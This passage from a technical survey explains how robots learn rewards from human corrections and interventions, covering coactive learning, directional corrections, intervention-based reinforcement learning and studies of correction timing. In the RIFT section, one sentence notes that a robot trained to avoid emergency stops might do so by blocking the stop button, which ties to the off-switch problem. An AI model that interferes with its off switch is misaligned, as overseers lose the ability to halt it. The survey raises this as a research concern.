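The left side is the improvement the person made, and the bracket on the right is the largest improvement available. With s = 0, the person always achieves at least a fraction α of that largest improvement. The *slack* s is zero or positive and measures how far a particular correction falls short of this standard. Any correction, even one that makes things worse, satisfies the condition if s is large enough.

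Regret in a round is R(ξ*) − R(ξ_r). If no feature vector is longer than B, the average regret over T rounds is at most

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / αT + 2B‖θ*‖ / α√T

Without slack, only the second term remains. It halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and it doubles when people achieve half as much of the possible improvement. The system does not need the value of α, which appears only in the analysis. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already given the same algorithm and bound.

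### Why the proof needs no optimal feedback

The proof has four steps. The first shows that the learned weights cannot grow quickly. Each update changes the squared length of the weight vector by 2θ·ΔΦ + ‖ΔΦ‖², where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). The system proposed the option that scored highest under θ, so the person's version cannot score higher, and θ·ΔΦ is zero or negative. The second term, ‖ΔΦ‖², is at most 4B². After T rounds, the weight vector therefore has length at most 2B√T.

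The second step takes the dot product of the learned weights θ and the true weights θ*. Since θ is the sum of the differences ΔΦ, θ*·θ is the sum of the person's improvements, measured by their own reward. The third step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound this dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2B‖θ*‖√T.

The optimal response appears only in the last step of the proof, and nobody ever has to show it to the system. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack, so a limit on the total improvement also limits the total regret. Dividing by αT gives the bound. The person's improvements must shrink on average as the rounds go on, so if the person always fixes the same share of the error, the error must shrink too.

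Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if every correction is optimal. Their example is a series of situations that each depend on a different feature, so nothing learned in one helps with the next.

### The cup again

The person who pushed the cup from 80 cm to 50 cm, but wanted it at 20 cm, closed half the distance. If reward falls in proportion to distance, that push has α = 0.5. With the squared cost from the earlier example, the cost of the height falls from 3,600 to 900, which is three quarters of the possible improvement, so α = 0.75.

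In this task, the preference perceptron learns weights on two features, h and h², where h is the cup's height in metres. The true weights are 0.4 and −1, because the person's reward −(h − 0.2)² equals 0.4h − h² apart from a constant. The robot can choose any height from 0 to 1, and we assume the person always moves the cup halfway to the ideal. The first push, from 0.8 to 0.5, changes the weights from zero to −0.3 and −0.39. Both weights now penalise height, so the robot overreacts and slides the cup along the table. The person lifts it to 0.1, and has to do so four times before the robot raises it to 0.143. After the next two corrections, the robot chooses 0.189 and then 0.198.

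After seven corrections, the robot is 2 mm from a height the person never showed it. A learner that treated the first push as an optimal demonstration would have settled on 50 cm. The robot did not need to know λ, the weight of effort. A person with λ = 2 would stop earlier each time, and α would be 0.56 instead of 0.75. The guarantee would be weaker, but it would still lead the robot to the right height.

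This works because the person in the example always pushes, however small the error. If the person instead left the cup alone whenever it was within 5 cm of the ideal, the corrections would end once the robot reached 25 cm, and the robot would stay there. Every later round would add slack to the bound, so its first term would never vanish. People usually stop correcting once the behaviour is acceptable, so it is safer to claim that coactive learning leads to acceptable behaviour than to claim that it leads to ideal behaviour.

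The guarantee also depends on the reward being linear in known features. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives coactive learning from a more general algorithm for corrective feedback in robotics. The general analysis only limits total regret to growing in proportion to the number of rounds, which does not rule out a robot that never improves. The paper needs the linear form to recover the √T limit.

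### Do people's corrections improve things?

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their assumption against an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list, then compared the new list with the original using five assessors' relevance judgements. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the clicks had not changed the list. About a third of the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and their clicks were informative too.

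About one correction in ten was therefore harmful. One version of the bound allows for occasional bad corrections if the good ones outweigh them, because it requires feedback to be α-informative only on average over the person's possible responses.

The two researchers then simulated users who ranked web pages from a Yahoo dataset. Regret was lower with α = 1 than with α = 0.1, but by much less than the factor of ten that the bound allows, because simulated users who had to make at least a small improvement often made a large one. When the feedback came from human relevance ratings, which no linear reward could reproduce exactly, average regret levelled off above zero. The perceptron still did better over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method, which the researchers retrained on the accumulated feedback. The perceptron took 30 minutes to run, and the support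 vector machine took about 20 hours.

### Teaching robots by small improvements

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the method to two-armed robots that moved household objects and groceries. Demonstrating a task on such a robot is hard because the person has to specify every joint's position at every moment. Their users instead watched the robot's proposed trajectory in a simulator and only had to improve on it. They could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or correct one waypoint. To correct a waypoint, they either moved the robot's arm by hand, in a mode that cancels its weight, or dragged a marker on a screen.

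The features described how the arm and the object moved, and how close the object came to other things. Each object also had labels such as fragile, sharp, hot or electronic. The robot learned weights for pairs of labels, so it could learn to keep liquids away from electronic devices in general instead of learning a separate rule for each bowl and laptop.

Jain and colleagues compared their perceptron with an online version of maximum margin planning, which treats every piece of feedback as an optimal demonstration. Experts had rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored each method by how highly the experts had rated the trajectory it put first. A score of 1 means that the method always picked a top-rated trajectory. The table gives average scores over 20 rounds of feedback for robots that started untrained.

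| Method | Grocery checkout | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, feedback taken as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Maximum margin planning, feedback taken as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The researchers attribute the gap to contradictory examples, which accumulate when a learner treats every partial improvement as the ideal. The gap varied a lot across household tasks. In tasks that mainly concerned the object itself, such as pouring, maximum margin planning scored 0.83 and the perceptron scored 0.93. In tasks near people, they scored 0.36 and 0.78. The two methods also compute their weights differently, so the assumption about feedback may not explain the whole gap.

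In a small user study, five people trained one robot on ten checkout tasks and two people trained the other on household tasks. They gave feedback until they were satisfied, which took about three choices from the ranked list and two waypoint corrections per task. Each checkout task took 5.5 minutes on average. After about five pieces of feedback, users rated the learned trajectories above those of a system trained directly on the experts' ratings. The users were rating trajectories they had trained the robot to produce, and two of them seem to have disagreed with the experts about what makes a trajectory good, so this result partly reflects the advantage of learning from the person who will judge the outcome.

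### Using only the direction

A correction can move the robot in the right direction but go too far. When the cup is at 80 cm, any downward push that stops above the table is an improvement, but when it is at 24 cm, a push of more than 8 cm leaves it further from the ideal than before. The margin for error shrinks as the robot gets better, so the improvement assumption is hardest to meet when the robot has nearly learned the task.

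Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, therefore ignore the size of a correction. They work with a cost J, which is the negative of a reward, and assume only that a correction a to the robot's motor inputs satisfies

−∇J(θ*)·a > 0

The gradient ∇J(θ*) is the direction in which the person's true cost rises fastest from the robot's current motion. A correction meets the condition if a small step in its direction would lower that cost. Half of all possible directions meet the condition, however close the robot's motion is to the ideal.

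With one unknown, the method amounts to bisection. Suppose the ideal height lies between 0 and 100 cm. The robot tries 50 cm and the person signals "down", which rules out everything above 50 cm. The robot tries 25 cm, and the person signals "down" again. It then tries 12.5 cm and 18.75 cm, and the person signals "up" both times. After four signals, the ideal height must lie between 18.75 and 25 cm, even though the person never indicated how far to move.

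With several weights, the possible values fill a region of space instead of an interval. Jin and colleagues show that each correction defines a plane through this region, with the true weights on a known side. The plane passes through the robot's current guess. The robot has planned the best motion for that guess, so under the guess a small change to the motion in any direction makes no difference to the cost. The guess therefore lies on the boundary between weights for which the correction lowers the cost and weights for which it raises the cost. The robot discards the part of the region on the wrong side of the plane and chooses a new guess from what remains. Optimisation researchers call this a *cutting-plane* method.

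A plane through a guess near the edge of the region might remove only a sliver, so the robot guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. According to a theorem that Jin and colleagues take from earlier work on optimisation, a cut through that point leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume with r weights. With four weights, each correction removes at least a quarter of the remaining volume, so the volume shrinks exponentially. In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum, where each of four weights could lie between 0 and 5, the proof guaranteed the chosen precision after at most 55 corrections.

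This result concerns the weights themselves, whereas the coactive bound concerns the reward that the robot's behaviour earns. Jin and colleagues ran the perceptron-style update on the same pendulum with three sizes of correction. In two of the runs, it settled on wrong weights that still produced the right motion. Wrong weights would not matter if the robot only repeated one task, but they may make it behave badly when the task changes.

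The proof of convergence does not guarantee that every weight is learned, because a region can lose almost all its volume and still be long in one direction. If no correction affects the tilt of the cup, for example, the region shrinks to a thin needle along the tilt axis, and every value of the tilt weight remains possible. The method does, however, settle the scale of the weights, which behaviour alone normally leaves open, because Jin and colleagues include a cost for missing the goal and fix its weight in advance.

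Cutting also makes mistakes permanent. If the person mistakenly signals "up" when the cup is at 25 cm, the method rules out every height below 25 cm, including the ideal one. In coactive learning, the same mistake adds some slack, and later corrections can undo it. To reduce the risk of a wrong cut, Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way.

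Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's engineering college tested the method by using a keyboard to correct two simulated robots. One was an arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the other was a four-rotor drone that had to fly through a gate. Neither robot had any information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, and a round counted as a failure if the person used up the permitted number of corrections.

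| | Directional method | Method that also uses size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. However, a keyboard has no natural way to express force, so the study measured the size of a correction by how long the person held the key. The method that uses size might do better with people who push a real arm, because they can feel how hard they are pushing. The study also counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the course, so it did not test whether the learned weights were right.

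A novice who had practised on the simulated game then taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. On the first flight it passed to the right of the gate, and on the second it flew too low. On the third it came so close to the left pillar that it triggered an emergency stop, but the novice had already pressed a key, and that correction still counted. The fourth flight succeeded after these three corrections, though this was a single run with one person.

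### One formula, different sets of options

These methods seem to rest on different theories of what a correction means. *Reward-rational choice*, the choice-set model of Jeon and colleagues, offers a way to compare them. Its *grounding function* maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over several trajectories. If someone tells a robot "Do not go over the water", the options are the sentences the person could have said, and the grounding function maps this sentence to all the trajectories that stay off the water, each equally likely.

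The same push can count as a *correction* or an *improvement* in this framework, depending on the options the learner has in mind.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for | What follows if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself | No trajectory is better than the one shown |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself | The chosen one is at least as good as the other |
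| Correction | Every displacement the person could have applied at that moment | The robot's plan, smoothly deformed to include the displacement | No other displacement would have given a better trajectory |
| Improvement | The robot's plan and the improved trajectory | Itself | The improved trajectory is at least as good as the plan |
| Stop | Press the button or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the rest of the plan | Standing still is at least as good as carrying on |

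In the cup example, the full set of displacements includes every height the person could have pushed the cup to. Choosing 50 cm from that set implies that 50 cm is the ideal. If the set contains only 80 and 50 cm, the same push implies only that the ideal is below 65 cm. Both cases use the same formula for the person's choice and differ only in the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set, so a designer can get it wrong and draw worse conclusions about the reward.

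They also interpret the perceptron differently from how Jain and colleagues presented it. They argue that it does treat the improved trajectory as a demonstration, but takes only one step towards the weights that would best explain it. The cup run shows why the two interpretations are compatible. The first step moved the robot's weights towards favouring a lower cup, as a demonstration at 50 cm would have done, but the robot then made a new attempt, and the next correction started from there.

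Expressing feedback as choices also lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback. Each choice has a probability under every candidate reward, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward after a demonstration, and again after a correction or a stop. Mehta and Losey's unified method similarly trains one reward model on demonstrations, corrections and preferences. The model learns to score the trajectory that the person showed, produced or chose higher than the alternatives. For a correction, the robot's original motion serves as an alternative, so the robot need not ask the person anything more. This training assumes only that the corrected motion is better than the original, not that it is optimal. But comparing two whole motions does not show which of the many differences between them mattered to the person.

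### Correcting the surroundings

Ngui and colleagues reduce that ambiguity by having the person edit the environment while the robot's motion stays fixed. Every option then has the same speed, posture and path length, so none of these can explain the person's choice. The edited environment is still only an improvement, since the person stops once it makes the motion acceptable.

Their learner uses *feature traces*, sequences that run from a situation where some feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, the person can start with the arm above the laptop and move the arm away, or leave the arm's motion unchanged and move the laptop. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. Earlier work on feature traces used only the robot's movements.

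Whether the network learns the same feature from both kinds of trace depends on how it represents the scene. The *relational model* describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right. It was the only model that learned a consistent feature from both kinds of trace. Two *graph models*, which learn the relations between objects instead of being given them, learned from the edits to avoid the laptop but avoided much too wide an area around it.

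The graph models did better than the earlier method when a preference depended on what the robot was carrying. In this test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but could ignore it when carrying a closed one. The researchers supplied robot movements for the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces for the closed cup. The graph models made almost no error with the closed cup, while the earlier method, which had no information about whether the cup was open, learned the same feature for both.

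Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could also place an object exactly where the robot's motion stops being acceptable. The robot might then learn how much the person cares about distance from the laptop compared with keeping the path short. It cannot learn this from knowing only that a correction is an improvement, or only the correction's direction. The researchers have not yet tested this idea.

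## What do the timing of an intervention and its absence reveal?

In coactive learning, a robot's weights change only when the person corrects its behaviour, so it learns nothing from a round without a correction. But if a person watches a robot and does not step in, the robot's behaviour was probably good enough.

Suppose a robot raises a cup from 20 cm above the table at 10 cm per second, and a person grabs its arm when the cup reaches 35 cm. The person's not intervening earlier suggests that lower heights were acceptable, and the robot can take 35 cm as an estimate of the highest they will tolerate. That estimate depends on how fast they reacted. If they needed a second to notice the problem and reach for the arm, their limit was 25 cm, and the robot would wrongly conclude that 30 cm is acceptable if it ignored this delay.

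### Why silence is weaker evidence than an intervention

People also stay silent because they are looking elsewhere, or because the problem isn't worth the effort of getting up. But silence from an attentive person can be fairly strong evidence that the robot is behaving well. Suppose such a person steps in 90 per cent of the time when the robot behaves badly and 5 per cent of the time when it behaves well. An intervention is then 18 times as likely when the robot behaves badly, and silence is 9.5 times as likely when it behaves well.

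If the person is distracted half the time and never intervenes while distracted, both intervention rates halve, to 45 and 2.5 per cent. An intervention is still 18 times as likely when the robot is behaving badly as when it is behaving well. But silence is now only 1.8 times as likely when the robot is behaving well as when it is behaving badly, because the person would be silent 55 per cent of the time even if the robot were behaving badly.

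A longer silence is not necessarily stronger evidence of good behaviour. If the person is either attentive or distracted for a whole run, ten silent seconds favour good behaviour by about 1.6 to 1. A learner that treats each second as independent evidence would multiply the per-second ratios and get about 300 to 1.

Someone who is reluctant to intervene ignores small problems but still deals with large ones, so their silence rules out only serious mistakes, while their interventions indicate that something has gone badly wrong. A learner therefore needs to model when people intervene as well as what they do when they intervene.

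### Good enough, or not

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) developed such a model for driving. Their expert watches a car drive itself, takes over when it starts to skid off the track, brings it back and returns control. HG-DAgger, an earlier method, learns only from what the expert does during takeovers. A car trained this way may learn to recover from the edge of the track but not to stay away from it.

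Spencer and colleagues assume that the person considers some combinations of state and action good enough. The person never intervenes while the robot stays among these, takes over as soon as it leaves them, and steers it back. The learner gives each action a in state s a cost Q(s, a), where lower is better, and tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B, if the robot took the action and the person let it continue
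- Q(s, a) > B, if the robot took the action shortly before the person stepped in
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′, if the person took action a during a takeover

The learner's penalty is proportional to how far it violates each condition. The robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. The threshold B can be any number, since shifting all the costs shifts the threshold with them.

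The second condition partly allows for slow reactions. The designer labels a chosen fraction of the robot's run, counted back from the takeover, as bad. The designer can also label the start of the takeover as bad, because the person may be doing the right thing in a place where the car should not have been. The learner treats some of the mistakes that led to the takeover as acceptable if the fraction is too small, and penalises good driving if it is too large.

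In tests on a real and a simulated car, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving. It needs so little data because it learns less about the person's preferences. When the person does not intervene, the method treats the action as acceptable but does not rank it against other acceptable actions. In the cup example, the robot would learn that the cup should stay below some height, but not that the person likes it best at 20 cm.

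### Treating an intervention as a penalty

The third condition assumes that people act well once they take over. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption because it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the intervention shows that something was wrong, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than to slam on its brakes.

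Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives the robot the reward

r(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = −1 if the person intervenes at step t, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that maximises the total reward. The penalty goes to the last action before the intervention, but the algorithm also lowers the value of earlier actions that made the intervention likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, an intervention 50 steps later still counts for about 60 per cent of its full weight. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much of the run to label as bad.

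This reward substitutes for the person's reward function rather than estimating it. It gives every uninterrupted step the highest possible score, so it doesn't distinguish excellent behaviour from behaviour that the person barely tolerated or didn't see.

Whether the substitute works depends on when people intervene. For their simulations and proofs, Luo and colleagues assume that

P(intervene | s) = p if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − p otherwise.

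Here Q_ref is the value function the person uses to judge actions, where higher is better. π_exp(s) is what the person would do in state s, π(s) is what the robot does, and δ is how much worse the robot's action can be before the person objects. The probability p is typically 0.95. Judgement and skill are separate in this rule, so someone can judge well when the robot is failing without being able to do the task well themselves.

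Under this rule, and provided that the person would see no reason to interrupt either their own policy or the one they judge by, the reward the robot loses satisfies

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the total reward of the best policy and V that of the learned one. V_ref and V_exp are the totals for the policy behind the person's judgement and for the person's own policy. The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures how often the robot's choices differ from theirs. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum, so learning from interventions has the better guarantee when people judge better than they act. The last term is the reward that can be lost when small flaws that nobody objects to add up over a long task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this term equals 10, out of a possible total of 100.

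The researchers tested the method on simulated robots with simulated supervisors of varying skill. In a walking task, one supervisor achieved only about 20 per cent of the reference score. The robot reached 103 per cent when this supervisor intervened according to the rule above, but only 19 per cent when the interventions came at random. HG-DAgger reached 12 per cent. In a hopping task, the robot reached 75 per cent even with random interventions from a weak supervisor, compared with 108 per cent with the rule. Random timing carries no information about the task, so some of that performance must have come from another source, perhaps the data the robot started with. Performance also fell when the researchers made the supervisor's judgement less accurate.

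With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds of interaction, or about 20 minutes. In seven rounds, it learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. The timing of human interventions can therefore be informative enough to learn such tasks, where the operator watches closely and the goal is clear.

### Stepping in when it is worth the effort

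*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) adds effort and expectation to the model of the person. People have to decide whether to step in before they see the robot's next action, so they rely on a prediction. If a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the person steps in because they expect the robot to hit it. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to step in, because a collision would do less damage.

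The method, model-based intervention learning, assumes that a person who would take action a_h steps in with probability

P(intervene | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q is again a value, so higher is better. The expectation E averages over the actions a′ that the person thinks the robot might take, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The margin c represents effort. If the person's action would be better by exactly c, they step in half the time.

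The person chooses a_h by the Boltzmann model, with probability π_h(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). It follows that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

so the learner can replace every difference in value with a difference in log-probability. It never has to compute Q or know the reward. It trains one neural network to represent the person's policy and another to represent what the person expects of the robot, and adjusts both until they predict when the person stepped in. It also fits the first network to the actions the person took. Afterwards the robot uses that network as its own policy.

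The next table compares the three rules when the person's action would be better than the robot's by different amounts. It assumes a threshold of 1.5 in each case, p = 0.95, and a person who predicts the robot correctly. Spencer and colleagues do not define their boundary relative to the person's own action, so placing it at 1.5 is a simplification.

| Advantage of the person's action | Spencer and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Korkmaz and Bıyık |
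|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 69% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 93% |

If the robot's action is worse by 2, the person never stays silent under the first rule, but does so 5 per cent of the time under the second and 31 per cent under the last, smooth rule. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour under the smooth rule.

None of the rules has a separate term for a person who isn't watching. Lowering p makes silence less informative, but it also adds false alarms, because p controls both. A distracted person misses more problems without raising more false alarms. Raising c also makes silence less informative, but it treats all silence as reluctance, so the learner would infer that each intervention responded to a serious problem. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task instead of estimating it from the person's behaviour, so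 an error in c can mislead the learner much as an error in λ did when the person pushed the cup only part of the way.

In simulations, the method matched or beat methods that use interventions without modelling why they occur. However, the simulated people followed the same intervention model that the learner assumed. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of three runs each.

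A study with ten participants tested the intervention model more directly. People intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so always predicting no intervention would be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The model predicted interventions better than both this rule and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Participants had watched three runs of the robot beforehand, which should have made their expectations more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the model assumes accurate expectations and considers only the current state, whereas people sometimes wait to see whether the robot will recover.

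### When avoiding stops is not doing the task

A robot that minimises interventions will do the task well only if every way of avoiding them is also a good way of doing the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out when this is true. They study the simplest kind of intervention, an emergency stop. When the robot takes action a in state s, the person presses a button with probability φ(s, a), which ends the run.

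For any policy, let d(s, a) be the share of time the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The rate of stops is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

This is a weighted sum, and the possible values of d form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. A weighted sum always reaches its minimum at a corner of a polytope or along a whole edge or side, all of which are called *faces*.

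Suppose a lander can only land, hover or crash, and its policies are mixtures of the three. If the person stops only crashes, every policy that never crashes avoids stops completely, so the robot has no reason to prefer landing to hovering, however many runs it observes. If the person also stops the lander when it hovers, only the policy that always lands avoids stops completely.

In general, the stops identify the right policy if the best policy is deterministic and the person stops every action that departs from it. If the person stops only one bad action in one state, many policies remain possible. For cases in between, Pronovost and colleagues measure how much the true reward can differ between two policies that both minimise stops. If the difference is never more than ε, any of these policies is within ε of the best one among them. This guarantee does not compare the robot's policy with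 policies that the person would stop, so if the best way to do a task looks alarming and the person always stops it, the robot will learn to do something else.

When two or more patterns of behaviour minimise stops, no rule for choosing between them picks the best one under every possible reward. The robot needs information from a source other than the stops to tell which is best.

The researchers take it from the policy the robot had before the stops began, which might come from imitating demonstrations. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), maximises the expected value of

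Σ γᵗ(−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)))

where π₀ is the earlier policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old ones and is zero if they are the same. If ω is very small, avoiding stops comes first, and the robot uses its earlier habits to choose among the policies that remain. This calculation assumes that at least one policy avoids stops altogether. The method of Luo and colleagues corresponds to having no habits to fall back on, so it favours varied behaviour among whatever the person does not stop.

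In a lunar lander simulation, a simulated supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, whereas one trained with RIFT landed. RIFT's advantage was greatest when the stops carried little information and the earlier policy was good. It also did better when stops came several steps late, which makes it harder to tell which action caused the problem.

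As a check, the researchers built an earlier policy from the stops alone, so that it contained no other information about the task. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate, as the theory predicts. All the experiments used simulated supervisors, most of which compared the robot's action with the best possible one. A real supervisor may not know the best action, and a real robot might avoid stops in ways the simulations did not allow, such as by blocking the button. The off-switch game examines this danger.

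### What the moment of stepping in says about the goal

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines how informative timing is in practice, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint robot arm. The robot's task, repeated 64 times per person, was to place blocks of different shapes into matching coloured holes. The researchers made some of its plans slightly inaccurate or aimed them at the wrong hole. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for each success, but the robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus.

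The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would intervene. It used seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether the robot was heading straight for the goal and how clearly its movement showed where it was going. This model predicted interventions better than one that used only path efficiency, the usual basis for Boltzmann models of corrections. The researchers concluded that people respond to the history of the motion, not just its current state. But both models had access to the history, so the comparison shows only that people respond to more than efficiency. The Q-OIL study, discussed in the next section, found that people intervene when progress stalls.

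Timing can then help to identify the goal. If the block belonged in the red hole, a turn towards the blue one would make an intervention likely at that moment, and if it belonged in the blue hole, the same turn would give no cause for concern. Wang and colleagues combine this evidence with the position at which the person grasps the arm and the direction in which they first move it:

P(g | correction) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)ʷ · P(start | g)¹⁻ʷ

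Here g is a possible goal, t is the time of the intervention, ξ is the robot's planned trajectory, and w is the weight of the timing evidence, fixed at 0.8. Combining timing with position and direction identified the goal better than either kind of evidence alone when the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the trajectory. When the analysis included those corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone.

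Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go close to the goal. It was useful mainly for guessing the goal before the person had finished the correction.

Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished before they stepped in. A learner that took all the earlier silence as approval would treat most of an approach to the wrong hole as good behaviour. The participants were also paid to watch and had reason to think their corrections mattered, so silence is probably less informative in ordinary use. What silence means also depends on what people think of the robot. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the group found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

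### Value before and after the intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald trained their value function on 876 corrections from the same 120 people. The function scores the robot's state or motion relative to a possible goal, and it learns from preference pairs. If x is preferred to y, the function should score x higher, and the model gives this preference probability Φ((V(x) − V(y))/σ), where σ represents noise.

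The researchers compared the person's motion with the motion it replaced, either by average score over the whole trajectory or moment by moment. They also built pairs from the period before the intervention. For these, they assumed either that the value falls at every step until the person acts, or that it rises to a peak and then falls, as it might if the robot began well and went wrong later.

The falling-value assumption treats the person as growing less satisfied during silence, whereas the good-enough model gives all silent moments the same label. Taken literally, the assumption means the robot performed best at the start, which seems wrong for a robot that first makes progress and then errs. It still worked better than the assumption that satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls.

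The researchers tested the value functions on two tasks, inferring the goal and forecasting the time until the person stepped in. They scored goal inference by the KL divergence between the inferred distribution and a target centred on the true goal, where zero is perfect. The table shows average results for nonlinear value functions from the stage when the researchers selected their models.

| Preference pairs | Goal divergence | Forecast error |
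|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectories | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: falling value | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then fall | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Comparing moments was much better for finding the goal than comparing whole trajectories. An average over a trajectory can hide the part where the two motions differ most, and moment-by-moment comparison yields 30 pairs from each correction instead of one. The whole-trajectory results also varied a lot between runs. Every type of pair did far worse with linear value functions, where divergences were at least 1.5.

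Falling value gave the best forecasts. Shuffling the order of the scores before an intervention made forecasts less accurate for five of the six models in the final comparison, which is more direct evidence that the history of a motion matters. The exception was the moment-by-moment model, which was trained only on what happened after people stepped in. A model that combined moment-by-moment pairs with falling value did well on both tasks, and its accuracy did not drop significantly for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

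During training, the researchers also adjusted the value functions so that the inferred goal matched the true one. The low divergences in the goal results therefore show what a learner can infer from new corrections after training on examples with known goals, not what it could learn from corrections alone. The researchers did not use the learned values to control a robot, so they did not test whether a robot that planned with them would behave better or need fewer corrections.

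## How far from optimal are real corrections, and how can a learner tolerate the noise?

The methods described so far make different assumptions about how well people correct a robot. Spencer and colleagues assume that people act well once they take over. Coactive learning assumes only that people improve on the robot's behaviour, and Luo and colleagues trust people's judgement of when to step in but not what they do next. Checking any of these assumptions requires a standard of good behaviour that doesn't come from the people being studied.

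In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) built such a standard in simulation. Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks that involved lifting, placing or assembling objects. They could take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 trajectories and 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy on a reward for success. This gave them V*(s), the long-run value of being in state s, and Q*(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a there.

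### Stalled progress and clumsy corrections

If people react to bad actions, the robot's actions should look worse just before a takeover than at other times. They didn't. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was worth almost the same whether or not the person stepped in. The difference lay in the steps leading up to the takeover, when V* had typically levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose that a person intervenes with probability

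α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The best-fitting window k was nine steps and the threshold δ was −0.158, so the fitted rule responds to a clear fall in value, not just a standstill. The researchers tested the rule on human data they had not used for fitting.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
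| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Robot's current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but about five in six of its predictions are false alarms. According to the study's appendix, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instruction may explain part of the pattern. In Wang and colleagues' study of 120 people, interventions also depended on the history of the motion, which offers some independent support.

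The researchers then measured how good the corrections were. They scored each action by the ratio

n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

where n is the number of steps to the goal after an action and a* is the best action. When the only reward comes at the goal, an action's value is proportional to γⁿ, so the researchers could calculate n from Q*. A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrective actions averaged 3.16. Where the best action would lead to the goal in 20 steps, a correction with the average score would lead there in about 63. Corrections were costlier than demonstrations for every participant. The ratio is most sensitive near the goal, where wasting two steps can double the time left, so the average depends partly on where people stepped in.

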